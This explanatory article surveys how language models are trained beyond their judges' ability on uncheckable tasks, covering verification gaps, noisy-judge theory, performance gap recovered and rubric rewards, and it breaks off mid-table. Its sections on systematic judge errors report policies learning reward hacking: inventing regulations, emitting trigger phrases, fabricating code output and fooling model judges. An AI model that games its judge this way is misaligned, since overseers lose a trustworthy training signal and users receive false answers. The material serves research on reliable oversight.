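# Training language models beyond human performance on tasks whose outputs cannot be checked directly

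## What it means for an output to be uncheckable

A language model's output is uncheckable when no program can test it against a known answer and the people or models grading it cannot reliably tell good work from bad. A program can confirm the solution to a chess puzzle, but it cannot do the same for a business strategy, a diagnosis from incomplete notes or a forty-page legal argument. Much of what people want from language models is of this kind. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended text such as advice, explanation and fiction.

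Developers improve models by rewarding good outputs, so someone or something has to be able to recognise them. The model being trained is the *policy*. Its *judge* is the person or model whose verdicts on the outputs supply the training signal. The *ground truth* is the correct verdict on an output, whether or not it is known during training. As models get stronger, a *verification gap* can open between what the policy can produce and what its judge can reliably check.

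Mathematicians met such a gap in October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company pulled three of them for errors within 24 hours. Nobody can referee 722 research papers in a day. Better tools may narrow the gap again. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. No counterexample was found for 61% of 137 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in August and September 2026, up from 36% of 656 earlier papers. A search for counterexamples can miss errors, so the true share of sound papers may be lower in both periods.

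### How training uses a signal of quality

A language model first learns to predict text. This gives it broad knowledge, but it does not yet readily follow instructions, so developers train it further.

The simplest further training is imitation. People write good answers to sample requests, and training adjusts the model until it produces similar answers. Nobody grades the model's own attempts, so the only quality control is the choice of who writes the demonstrations. A model that imitates these writers well also learns their mistakes.

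In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own answers. Each answer earns a number, the *reward*, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Motwani and colleagues use a common recipe in which the policy writes a group of answers to the same request and training compares them with one another:

advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of its group

Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a tax question and the judge scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so two answers get an advantage of +0.5 and two get −0.5. If the judge had given all four a 1, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. If the judge had mistaken the bad answers for the good ones, the policy would learn to give bad tax advice.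 The judge doesn't need to be able to write the right answer, but its rewards must separate better answers from worse ones.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from people's judgements. Usually, people compare or rate a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a judge model read each solution to a mathematics problem eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program judges the output. For their comparison run with verifiable rewards, Kenton and colleagues gave a solution 1 if its final answer matched the answer on file and 0 otherwise.

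Even a program that checks outputs depends on a person who knew the answer, or knew how to write the test, before training began. Learning from demonstrations and learning from preferences depend on people more directly, because both assume high-quality human supervision, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their example of where this assumption fails, a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human graders could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly.

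### Why a check may be missing

Sometimes a check exists but takes too long or costs too much. Fact-checking a long essay may take longer than writing it, as the AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. AI agents that work for hours on one job raise the same difficulty. A single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which accompanies the paper of the same name. People cannot read that much text fast enough to keep up with training.

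In other cases the judge lacks the skill to check the output. A shop owner who reads no Japanese can see that the Japanese translation she ordered for her website arrived on time and looks tidy, but she can't tell whether it is any good. A bilingual friend could tell her in ten minutes.

Some outputs can't be checked when they are produced, even by an expert, because the result arrives years later. Wei's example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population.

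People also lack a shared standard for judging some kinds of work. Two guests at a funeral may disagree about whether the eulogy was good, even though both heard and understood every word.

These causes call for different remedies. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike describes supervision on hard tasks as a yes-or-no question whose true answer "is out there somewhere" but unavailable to the trainer. He proposes building stand-ins for the missing answer and using them to measure progress. This framing fits the essay, the translation and the diet, because more money, a better judge or more patience would settle each of them. It fits the eulogy badly, because hiring better critics only produces more opinions, and whoever trains the model has to decide whose taste counts.

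Wei lists the conditions that make a task easy to train on, and most of them correspond to these causes. People should agree on what a good solution is, but they do not for the eulogy. A check should take seconds and run on many solutions at once. The essay falls short of this, and the diet falls much further short. The verdict should closely track real quality, but an unskilled judge's verdict does not. His remaining condition, that solutions can be ranked by degree, affects how much a model learns from each verdict, since a pass or fail is still a check.

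Checkability also depends on what people have prepared in advance. Wei gives the examples of a mathematics competition's answer key and a programming exercise's test cases, which let a program mark thousands of attempts a minute. Without them, a grader has to redo the problem or read the code line by line. Developers have done this preparation for far more tasks in mathematics and programming than in other fields, which is partly why training has gone furthest in those two.

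Few tasks can be checked completely. Code can pass all its tests and still be hard to maintain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use maintainability as their example of what tests leave out, and they say nearly all tasks have some such "fuzzy" element. In school mathematics, comparing final answers does not reveal when a model reached the right number through faulty reasoning, which Kenton and colleagues list as a limit of their own accuracy measure.

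Research mathematics also mixes checkable and uncheckable parts, though less obviously. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The program establishes that the proof proves the statement written in Lean, but a person has to read that statement to judge whether it matches the problem mathematicians had been asking about. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that it did. The uncheckable part has shrunk from a whole proof to a few lines of definitions, which is a very large gain, but if those lines contained an error, the proof would be valid and still prove the wrong theorem.

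### What "beyond human" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three achievements, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

In the most modest sense, a policy exceeds human performance when it becomes better than its demonstrators. A reader who can't write a good short story may still be able to pick the best of ten, and a policy that learns from such picks can come to write better stories than the people it first imitated. The plan in Leike's 2024 talk relies on this. Hiring people to write examples of alignment research would bring a model to one level of ability, and having people evaluate the model's own research should bring it to a higher one, provided that they evaluate research better than they write it.

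A policy can become better than its judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues used a small model as the judge, which solved 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems on its own. A stronger policy, trained only on this judge's verdicts, started slightly below that level and reached 72.6% at its best. These were competition-style problems with known answers, and the result is no evidence that the policy had overtaken a good human contestant. The stronger model also had untapped ability from the start, so part of the judge's effect was to draw out existing skill, which researchers call *elicitation*.

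In its most demanding sense, "beyond human performance" means better than the best experts. A model meets this standard on a problem when it settles one that specialists have tried and failed to settle. The October 2026 mathematics results include such cases, and Leech and colleagues put at least three of them at the level of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Mathematics is also the field where a program can check the most. In strategy or medical judgement, it is hard to confirm that a model has passed the best experts, because they are usually the only available judges and an answer better than theirs may look to them like a mistake.

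### Whether checking is easier than doing

Most hopes of training a policy to outperform its judge rest on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. Leike has argued for this idea several times. In an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. A person will not find all the bugs in it, but can check a second model's claim that a certain line fails on a certain input.

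His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives examples from other areas. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in. Shoppers choose sensibly between smartphones they could not build. Employers evaluate staff in a fraction of the time the work takes, and if those evaluations were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be random.

Leike's essay also gives figures for academic research, the case closest to what he wants models to do. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours to write, and four reviews of three hours each take twelve. When two committees considered the same papers, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, but they would have agreed about 62% of the time, mostly on rejections, if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Agreement also doesn't show that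 the decisions were correct, because reviewers may agree only because they share a fashion. Leike claims only that the figures support his view for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

There is also experimental support from models judging their own work. Motwani and colleagues had a small model write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and keep the story that won most often. An outside model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen story to a single unselected one more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from, and the preference grew with the number of stories and the size of the small model. They call this a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that a model selects better than it writes. It is easily confused with a verification gap, which occurs when the judge cannot adequately evaluate what the policy writes. *The Future of Facts* (2026)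 adds that researchers use the longer phrase for several distinct phenomena, including the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. Because another language model made the final judgment, the experiment shows that the two models have similar taste, but it is weaker evidence that the chosen stories were better.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the general principle that checking is easier than doing in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. People often support the principle by appeal to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easier than doing in general.

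He then gives a counterexample. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program someone else might supply, whether it will stop. A reader of the post gave a more everyday example. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but a person who sees only the product must factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

These examples depend on the producer being able to choose an answer when the checker cannot. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this precise. If a question has one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposed answer by comparing the two, so checking is at most slightly harder than producing. When many answers are correct, the producer can pick an easy one, but the checker must judge whatever answer is proposed, including the hardest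 borderline case.

One commenter replied that a checker can refuse borderline cases. If the checker has to judge whether a pile of sand is over six inches tall, and the pile is only just over, it can ask for a taller one. If it has asked for a program that stops, it can send back any program that does not obviously stop. Another reader suggested requiring a proof with every answer and rejecting answers whose proofs are too hard to follow. Engineers already use a similar approach. Most websites do not let visitors post raw HTML, because it is difficult to tell harmless code from harmful code, so they offer a restricted format in which it is hard to write anything harmful.

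The reply works well unless someone is trying to deceive the checker, because a person who wants to hide a flaw will write a program that looks as if it obviously stops. The two sides then disagreed about how often a flaw stays hard to see even after someone has pointed it out. The commenter asked for an example of such a flaw. The other side replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that defeat checking, so the lack of recorded examples proves little. The commenter answered that one can look for these cases where the truth is available, and added that in some entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Looking where the truth is available is a sound method, and a dispute about a security hole ends when someone breaks in through it. But a dispute about a strategy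 or a research plan may allow no such demonstration, so the worry about unnoticed cases still applies there.

Leike's argument is stronger when a judge needs to confirm one specific thing about an output, such as that a Sudoku grid is full and consistent, that a cited bug is real, or that a phone is pleasant to hold. Wentworth's is stronger when the judge must establish that something is absent. One example is enough to show that code has a security hole, but showing that it has none means ruling out holes in every line and for every possible input, and a critic who keeps finding real bugs doesn't show that none remain. Leike grants several exceptions, including forged signatures, food supplements that only a laboratory can test, and code that a reviewer dares not run. He also concedes that outputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. This matters a good deal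 because training rewards whatever the judge accepts, so it can push an honest policy towards outputs that exploit the judge's errors, a failure known as *reward hacking*.

The examples of sport and smartphones show only that checking is easier than doing for the same person. Training a model beyond its judge's ability requires a weaker party to check a stronger one's work. Even if a task is easier to check than to do, checking it may still be too hard for the judge. For example, refereeing a proof is easier than finding it, but referees still miss errors.

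### Performance gap recovered

To compare training methods, researchers often report the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. It expresses how far a method has moved a model from some floor towards the score it could have reached with the ground truth:

PGR = (score with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered (PGR) for experiments in which a small model labels the training data for a large one. Their floor is the small model's own score, and their ceiling is the large model's score after training on true labels. A PGR of 0 means that the large model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have with true labels. PGR is negative if the large model does worse than its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition.

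In an invented example, a small model sorts medical queries into urgent and routine with 60% accuracy. A large model reaches 72% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on doctors' labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. Suppose an older training method already reached 70% with the small model's labels, and a researcher uses 70% instead of 60% as the baseline. The same large model's PGR falls to (72 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 0.2.

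Published studies measure performance gap recovered (PGR) from different floors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues use the weak teacher's score as the floor, and report a PGR of 0.23 for methods that two researchers tuned by hand and 0.97 for methods that AI agents found. Kenton and colleagues report 45% for training with debate, in which a second model argues against each solution. Their floor is 72.6%, the best score from ordinary training with the same judge. Debate reached 74.7%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%. If the floor were the judge's own score of 66.7%, debate would have recovered about 76% of the gap and ordinary training about 56%. The 0.97 and the 45% are therefore not directly comparable, and the two studies also used different tasks.

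PGR also depends on the distance between floor and ceiling. In the debate experiment, that distance was under five percentage points, so a gain of two points closed almost half the gap. The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the ground truth, so a policy with a PGR of 1 has matched that model and may be much worse or much better than a human expert.

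## When a learner can outperform the judge that trains it

A policy can learn to make few mistakes even when the judge that trains it makes many. This is possible because training compares the rewards of many answers, and correct answers can earn more on average even if the judge gets many individual cases wrong.

A policy can become more accurate than the judge that trains it. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so its verdicts are correct 70% of the time. A policy answers a tax question 100 times and gets it right 50 times. The judge accepts 35 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.5. Right answers earn 0.7 on average, an advantage of +0.2, and wrong answers earn 0.3, an advantage of −0.2. The judge's 30 wrong verdicts push training in the wrong direction, but its 70 correct ones outweigh them, so right answers become more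 common. A policy that is always right earns 0.7 per answer on average, the highest average this judge allows.

High judge accuracy does not guarantee progress either. If a policy already answers correctly 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also 90% accurate, but the policy learns nothing from it.

### Summaries that people preferred to human writing

An early experiment with RLHF showed how well a policy can perform when it is trained on noisy judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used the comparisons to train a reward model, which then scored the policy's summaries in place of people during training. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%.

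Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human summaries won 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy won about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries.

Labellers judged the policy's summaries to be better than the reference summaries, which Reddit users had written for their own posts. The commentary *learning to summarize with human feedback* notes that the reference summaries vary in quality, so beating them does not make a model superhuman. Labellers also supplied both the training signal and the final score, so any taste they shared affected both.

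The researchers also found that training policies harder against an earlier version of the reward model improved the summaries at first and then made them worse. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

### How two error rates set the direction of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a condition for when training with an imperfect judge improves a policy. It uses two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Statisticians call the difference between them Youden's index:

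J = TPR − FPR

The judge in the tax example has a J of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that tosses a coin has a J of 0. A judge that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative J.

Let p be the share of wrong answers among everything the policy writes in response to one question. Its average reward is

average reward = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p = TPR − J × p

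When J is positive, the average reward rises as p falls. This tells us which policy has the highest average reward, but not whether training reaches it or how quickly. To find out, Rad and colleagues tracked how p changes under the group recipe from the previous section. They used a common version that also divides each advantage by σ(p), the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, so after the division their advantage is larger by J/σ(p).

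Two more things determine how far a training step moves p. A step can shift probability from wrong answers to right ones only if the policy writes some of each, which contributes a factor of p(1 − p). A language model also turns internal scores into probabilities, and the same change in a score moves a probability a good deal near one half and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This contributes p(1 − p) a second time. Multiplying the parts gives

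rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ(p)) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps. In words, the share of wrong answers falls at a speed that grows with J. It falls fastest when the policy gets a question right about half the time, and it barely moves when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With the judge from the tax example, the rate is about 26 times higher for a question that the policy gets right half the time than for one that it gets right 5% of the time.

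Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy writes both right and wrong answers, so the direction of training depends on the sign of J. The share of wrong answers falls to zero if J is positive, and rises until the policy writes only wrong answers if J is negative. If J is 0, training has no systematic effect.

According to Rad and colleagues, the size of J affects only the speed of training. A judge with a J of 0.5 should bring the policy to the same result as a perfect judge, in roughly twice as many steps.

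This last conclusion needs a qualification, because developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from, as Stiennon and colleagues did. With the penalty, p settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J leaves more wrong answers at that point, so a worse judge produces a worse policy however long training lasts.

### Right answers that never appear

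If p is exactly 1, the rate of change is 0 for every judge, even a perfect one. Training can only make an answer more likely after the policy has produced it. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier, because the "support" of a policy is the set of answers it has some chance of giving.

In practice, the barrier begins before p reaches 1. If a policy finds the right answer once in a thousand attempts and training uses groups of eight attempts, fewer than one group in a hundred will contain a right answer. In the rest, an imperfect judge can only reward one wrong answer over another.

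Training can make a policy more reliable at problems it could already solve, or it can enable the policy to solve new ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found evidence of both in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, where they trained two small models to add and subtract long decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, training raised the share of problems that the Qwen model solved at the first attempt from 20.6% to 85.6%. But with 16 attempts per problem and less randomness in sampling, the untrained Qwen model had already solved 93.8%, and the trained one solved 91.0%, so training had made it reliable at problems it could already solve. The other model, OLMo, went from 81.0% to 96.2% with 16 attempts, so it gained problems that it had not solved before in that many tries.

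A policy that fails a question sixteen times may still have some chance of answering it correctly. The equation also treats each question separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on one question can make the right answer to another likely enough to appear. The barrier still matters for training beyond human performance, because the policy itself must produce the right answer at least occasionally.

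### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on programming problems, using unit tests as the ground truth. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems and randomly flipped the test verdicts at set rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. On 594 held-out problems, the untrained model solved about 12.8% on the first attempt. The trained models scored as follows.

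| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Training switched from improving the model to harming it where the theory predicts. A judge only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, while a judge that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved it. The experiment gives less support to the claim that all judges with a positive J eventually produce the same policy. The policies still differed after equal numbers of steps, and Rad and colleagues leave open where further training would have taken them.

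The two settings with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, with false positives doing more harm than false negatives. The σ(p) in the equation explains this better than the speed of convergence late in training, which Rad and colleagues connect it to. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, a judge that accepts 70% of wrong programs gives much more variable rewards than one that accepts none, so by the equation the policy learns less than half as fast. By Rad and colleagues' own formulas, the late stage favours the judge that never rejects a right program, but that judge trained the worse policy.

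Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a wider range of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and, with a set probability, reversed every test result for a group of 16 answers. Without noise, the model scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems late in training, where 1 means passing every test. Its score stayed within 0.01 of that at noise rates up to 20%, and fell by about 0.02 at 30%. Its best score fell from 0.900 without noise to 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%. With so few problems and runs, the true loss at 20% could still be almost 0.03.

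At a noise rate of 50%, J is 0, but the policy still scored higher than the untrained model's 0.487. The noise did not affect the penalty for answers without a properly marked code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

Plesner and colleagues also found that the arrangement of errors matters. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 0.891. Reversing the results of individual answers gave 0.864, and reversing single tests gave 0.854, though with only two runs each. Reversing a whole group makes training take a step in exactly the wrong direction, but steps from groups with correct verdicts outweigh it. Reversing individual results scrambles the ranking within the group.

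Other models tolerate less error in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compares 58 studies of imperfect rewards. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the tolerance reported in this literature may be partly specific to that family.

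### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real judges make mistakes for reasons. A judge may like confident openings, or skip checking the arithmetic when an answer looks thorough. Egashira and colleagues call an error random when it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic when it also depends on something else in the question or the answer. Random errors average out over many answers, but if a systematic error depends on something the policy can write, training may teach the policy to write it.

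Suppose that the judge in the tax example, which accepts 30% of ordinary wrong answers, accepts 90% of wrong answers that cite an invented regulation. At first, 50% of the policy's answers are right, 48% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% contain an invented citation. The judge's overall false positive rate is then 32.4% and J is 0.376, almost the same as before. But answers with invented citations receive an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for right answers, so the policy can maximize its reward by inventing a citation every time. Given enough training steps, its accuracy first rises, as ordinary wrong answers disappear, and then falls, as invented citations replace right answers. By the end, the judge accepts 90% of the policy's wrong answers, and J has fallen to −0.2.

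The judge must therefore reward right answers more than every kind of wrong answer the policy can learn to produce. A positive J on the policy's first outputs does not guarantee this.

Egashira and colleagues planted both sorts of error in their arithmetic checker. When the checker accepted a random half of the wrong answers, the Qwen model still solved 82.2% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model solved 64.3%, and when the word was "python", it solved 0.6%.

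The two words did different amounts of damage because the model answered differently when it used each one. Under the first rule, the model opened with "Certainly" and usually still did the sum correctly. Every such answer received the full reward, right or wrong, so the model had no differences in reward to learn from and stopped improving. Under the second rule, the model wrote Python code it couldn't run and made up the output.

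To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word trigger phrase. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in wrong answers and to a plateau if they tended to appear in right ones. Rare phrases from wrong answers mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

A model's starting habits therefore matter as much as the judge's flaws. One instruction-trained model never wrote "python", the word the judge wrongly rewarded, so the flaw did not affect it. The models also did not exploit the flaw when "python" earned a reward only half the time, because right answers still earned more.

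The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well training went. In one setup, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true sum. In another, it accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse.

Systematically rejecting right answers did much less harm than systematically accepting wrong ones. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the right answers, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

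Language models used as judges have flaws of this kind that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept anything with a certain type of opening. A policy trained against it came to output just the words "Thought Process:" 94% of the time. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's performance reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. Policies trained on written rubrics can also exploit their judges.

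Egashira and colleagues alternated the flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step was enough to get past most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

### When the answer key is wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the view that training tolerates a lot of error. Earlier researchers had trained a mathematics model on an answer key made up entirely of wrong answers, and had reported results within 5% of training on a correct key. Zhu and Kang rechecked the key and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, the model trained on the wrong key scored 9 points lower on the same test than one trained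 on a correct key, and about the same as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over several tests, the gap grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was.

They found that ordinary human error did similar damage. They had to correct 372 of the 600 exercises they sampled in writing database queries. Across five models, training on the original exercises gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

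Gupta and Joshi reconcile these results with the noise experiments by pointing to the kind of error. A random flip may affect a question on one occasion and not the next, but a wrong key affects it every time. The checker then rejects every right answer to that question and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative whenever the policy gives that wrong answer, and further training makes the policy worse on that question. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys also came from the model's own mistakes, so the policy was likely to give those answers. People who write grading instructions or reference answers for uncheckable tasks will make lasting errors like these more often than random ones.

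Some gains do not come from the judge at all. According to Gupta and Joshi, one group of researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards and saw its score on a standard mathematics test rise by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test problems before, a detail of the training recipe may have amplified good habits it already had, or strong models may gain in this way more generally.

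An improvement after training is weak evidence that the judge taught the policy anything, unless the same training with random rewards fails to produce it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) includes this comparison on mathematics problems. The policy's score rose from 72.2% to 76.8% when it was trained with a model judge, and by about 0.1 points when it was trained with random rewards. The study ran each condition only once, but the gap is large enough that the judge is the likely cause.

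### Measuring the judge before and during training

Better judges tend to train better policies. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares four judges used to train a model to operate phone apps. The most accurate, a rule-based checker that was right 94.6% of the time, led to a success rate of 54.6% on the easier tasks. A judge that was right 92.2% of the time led to 45.4%. Two other judges were each right 88.8% of the time, and the one that accepted fewer failed attempts led to 42.6%, compared with 39.9% for the other. The difference between these two disappeared on the full set of tasks when the comparison used the final version of each policy instead of the best one.

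Gupta and Joshi list as an open disagreement whether a developer choosing a judge should worry most about false positives or simply look for the highest J. They cite Plesner and colleagues for the first view, but Plesner and colleagues no longer take a side in the revised version of their work. Their experiment applied the errors to whole groups at once, and in that design swapping the two error rates makes almost no difference to what the policy learns. The evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives comes from Rad and colleagues' pair of runs and from the planted triggers.

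Whichever rule a developer follows, a measurement from before training goes out of date. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school arithmetic problems with eight model judges, in 12 pairings. Wang set each judge's acceptance threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. At the start, the judges accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers, so J was positive in every pairing. Late in training, they accepted 47% to 99%. At 99%, J can be at most 0.01, even if the judge accepts every right answer.

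No pairing of policy and judge improved accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points, and in the worst pairing accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when trained with true rewards, so the judges had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained little even with true rewards.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were often nearly right. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted it. Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones of the same family, but the problem affected all of them. The problem is not inevitable, since Kenton and colleagues' mathematics policy overtook its judge.

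A developer can estimate J by auditing a sample of the policy's outputs. Experts who have more time or information than the judge decide which answers are right, and the developer then counts how many right and wrong answers the judge accepted. If J is about 0.4, a sample of 200 right and 200 wrong answers gives a margin of error of roughly 0.09, and a sample of 50 of each gives about 0.18. Rad and colleagues warn that more training will not help if J is 0 or less. For work that no expert can assess, the developer has to audit similar tasks with known answers and hope that the judge makes the same mistakes on both.

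Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing model judges with answers designed to fool them. Further audits during training can catch a new trick before it dominates. In the tax example, the invented citations at first raise the false positive rate from 30% to 32.4%, a change too small to detect in an audit of 200 wrong answers. By the time half of the wrong answers contain an invented citation, the rate is 60%, and an audit of 50 wrong answers would detect the increase.

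## Training against a model judge with a written rubric

The question "Can I take these two medicines together?" has no answer key, because many replies would be good. A doctor could still list what a good reply should contain. A *rubric* is such a list, with a weight for each criterion. A model judge marks the policy's answer against every criterion, and the combined marks become the reward.

Rubrics replace one difficult judgment with several easier ones, and they have become a standard way to train models on open-ended tasks such as medical advice. However, a policy can exploit any mistakes the judge makes in applying the criteria and any omissions in the rubric.

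### From criteria to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure that much later work builds on. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts with reference answers. A language model used each reference answer to write a rubric for that prompt, with seven or eight criteria on average. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

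The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided whether each answer met each criterion, and the formula for the reward was

reward = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total weight of all the criteria)

Suppose a woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, the rubric for her question has four criteria, and the policy writes two answers.

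| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Names another painkiller to ask a pharmacist about | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | met | met |
| Avoids telling her to stop her tablets | 0.9 | met | met |

The weights add up to 2.9. Answer A scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76, and answer B scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. If these were the only answers in the group, the average would be 0.71, and A would have an advantage of +0.05 and B of −0.05. Training would favour A only slightly, even though B leaves out the warning she most needs. An empty answer would score 0.31, because it meets the criterion of not telling her to stop her tablets.

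The judge can also combine the marks itself, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. It reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This method gave the best results overall. Fixed weights are easier to inspect but hard to set well.

### Rubrics compared with other signals

The simplest alternative is to ask the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric-trained policies scored higher than policies trained on such ratings, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with doctors' rubrics, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains, not percentage points.

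GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the HealthBench grader in this comparison, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well on HealthBench too. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more trustworthy, because that test has an answer key.

Gunjal and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer it is based on. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

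| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
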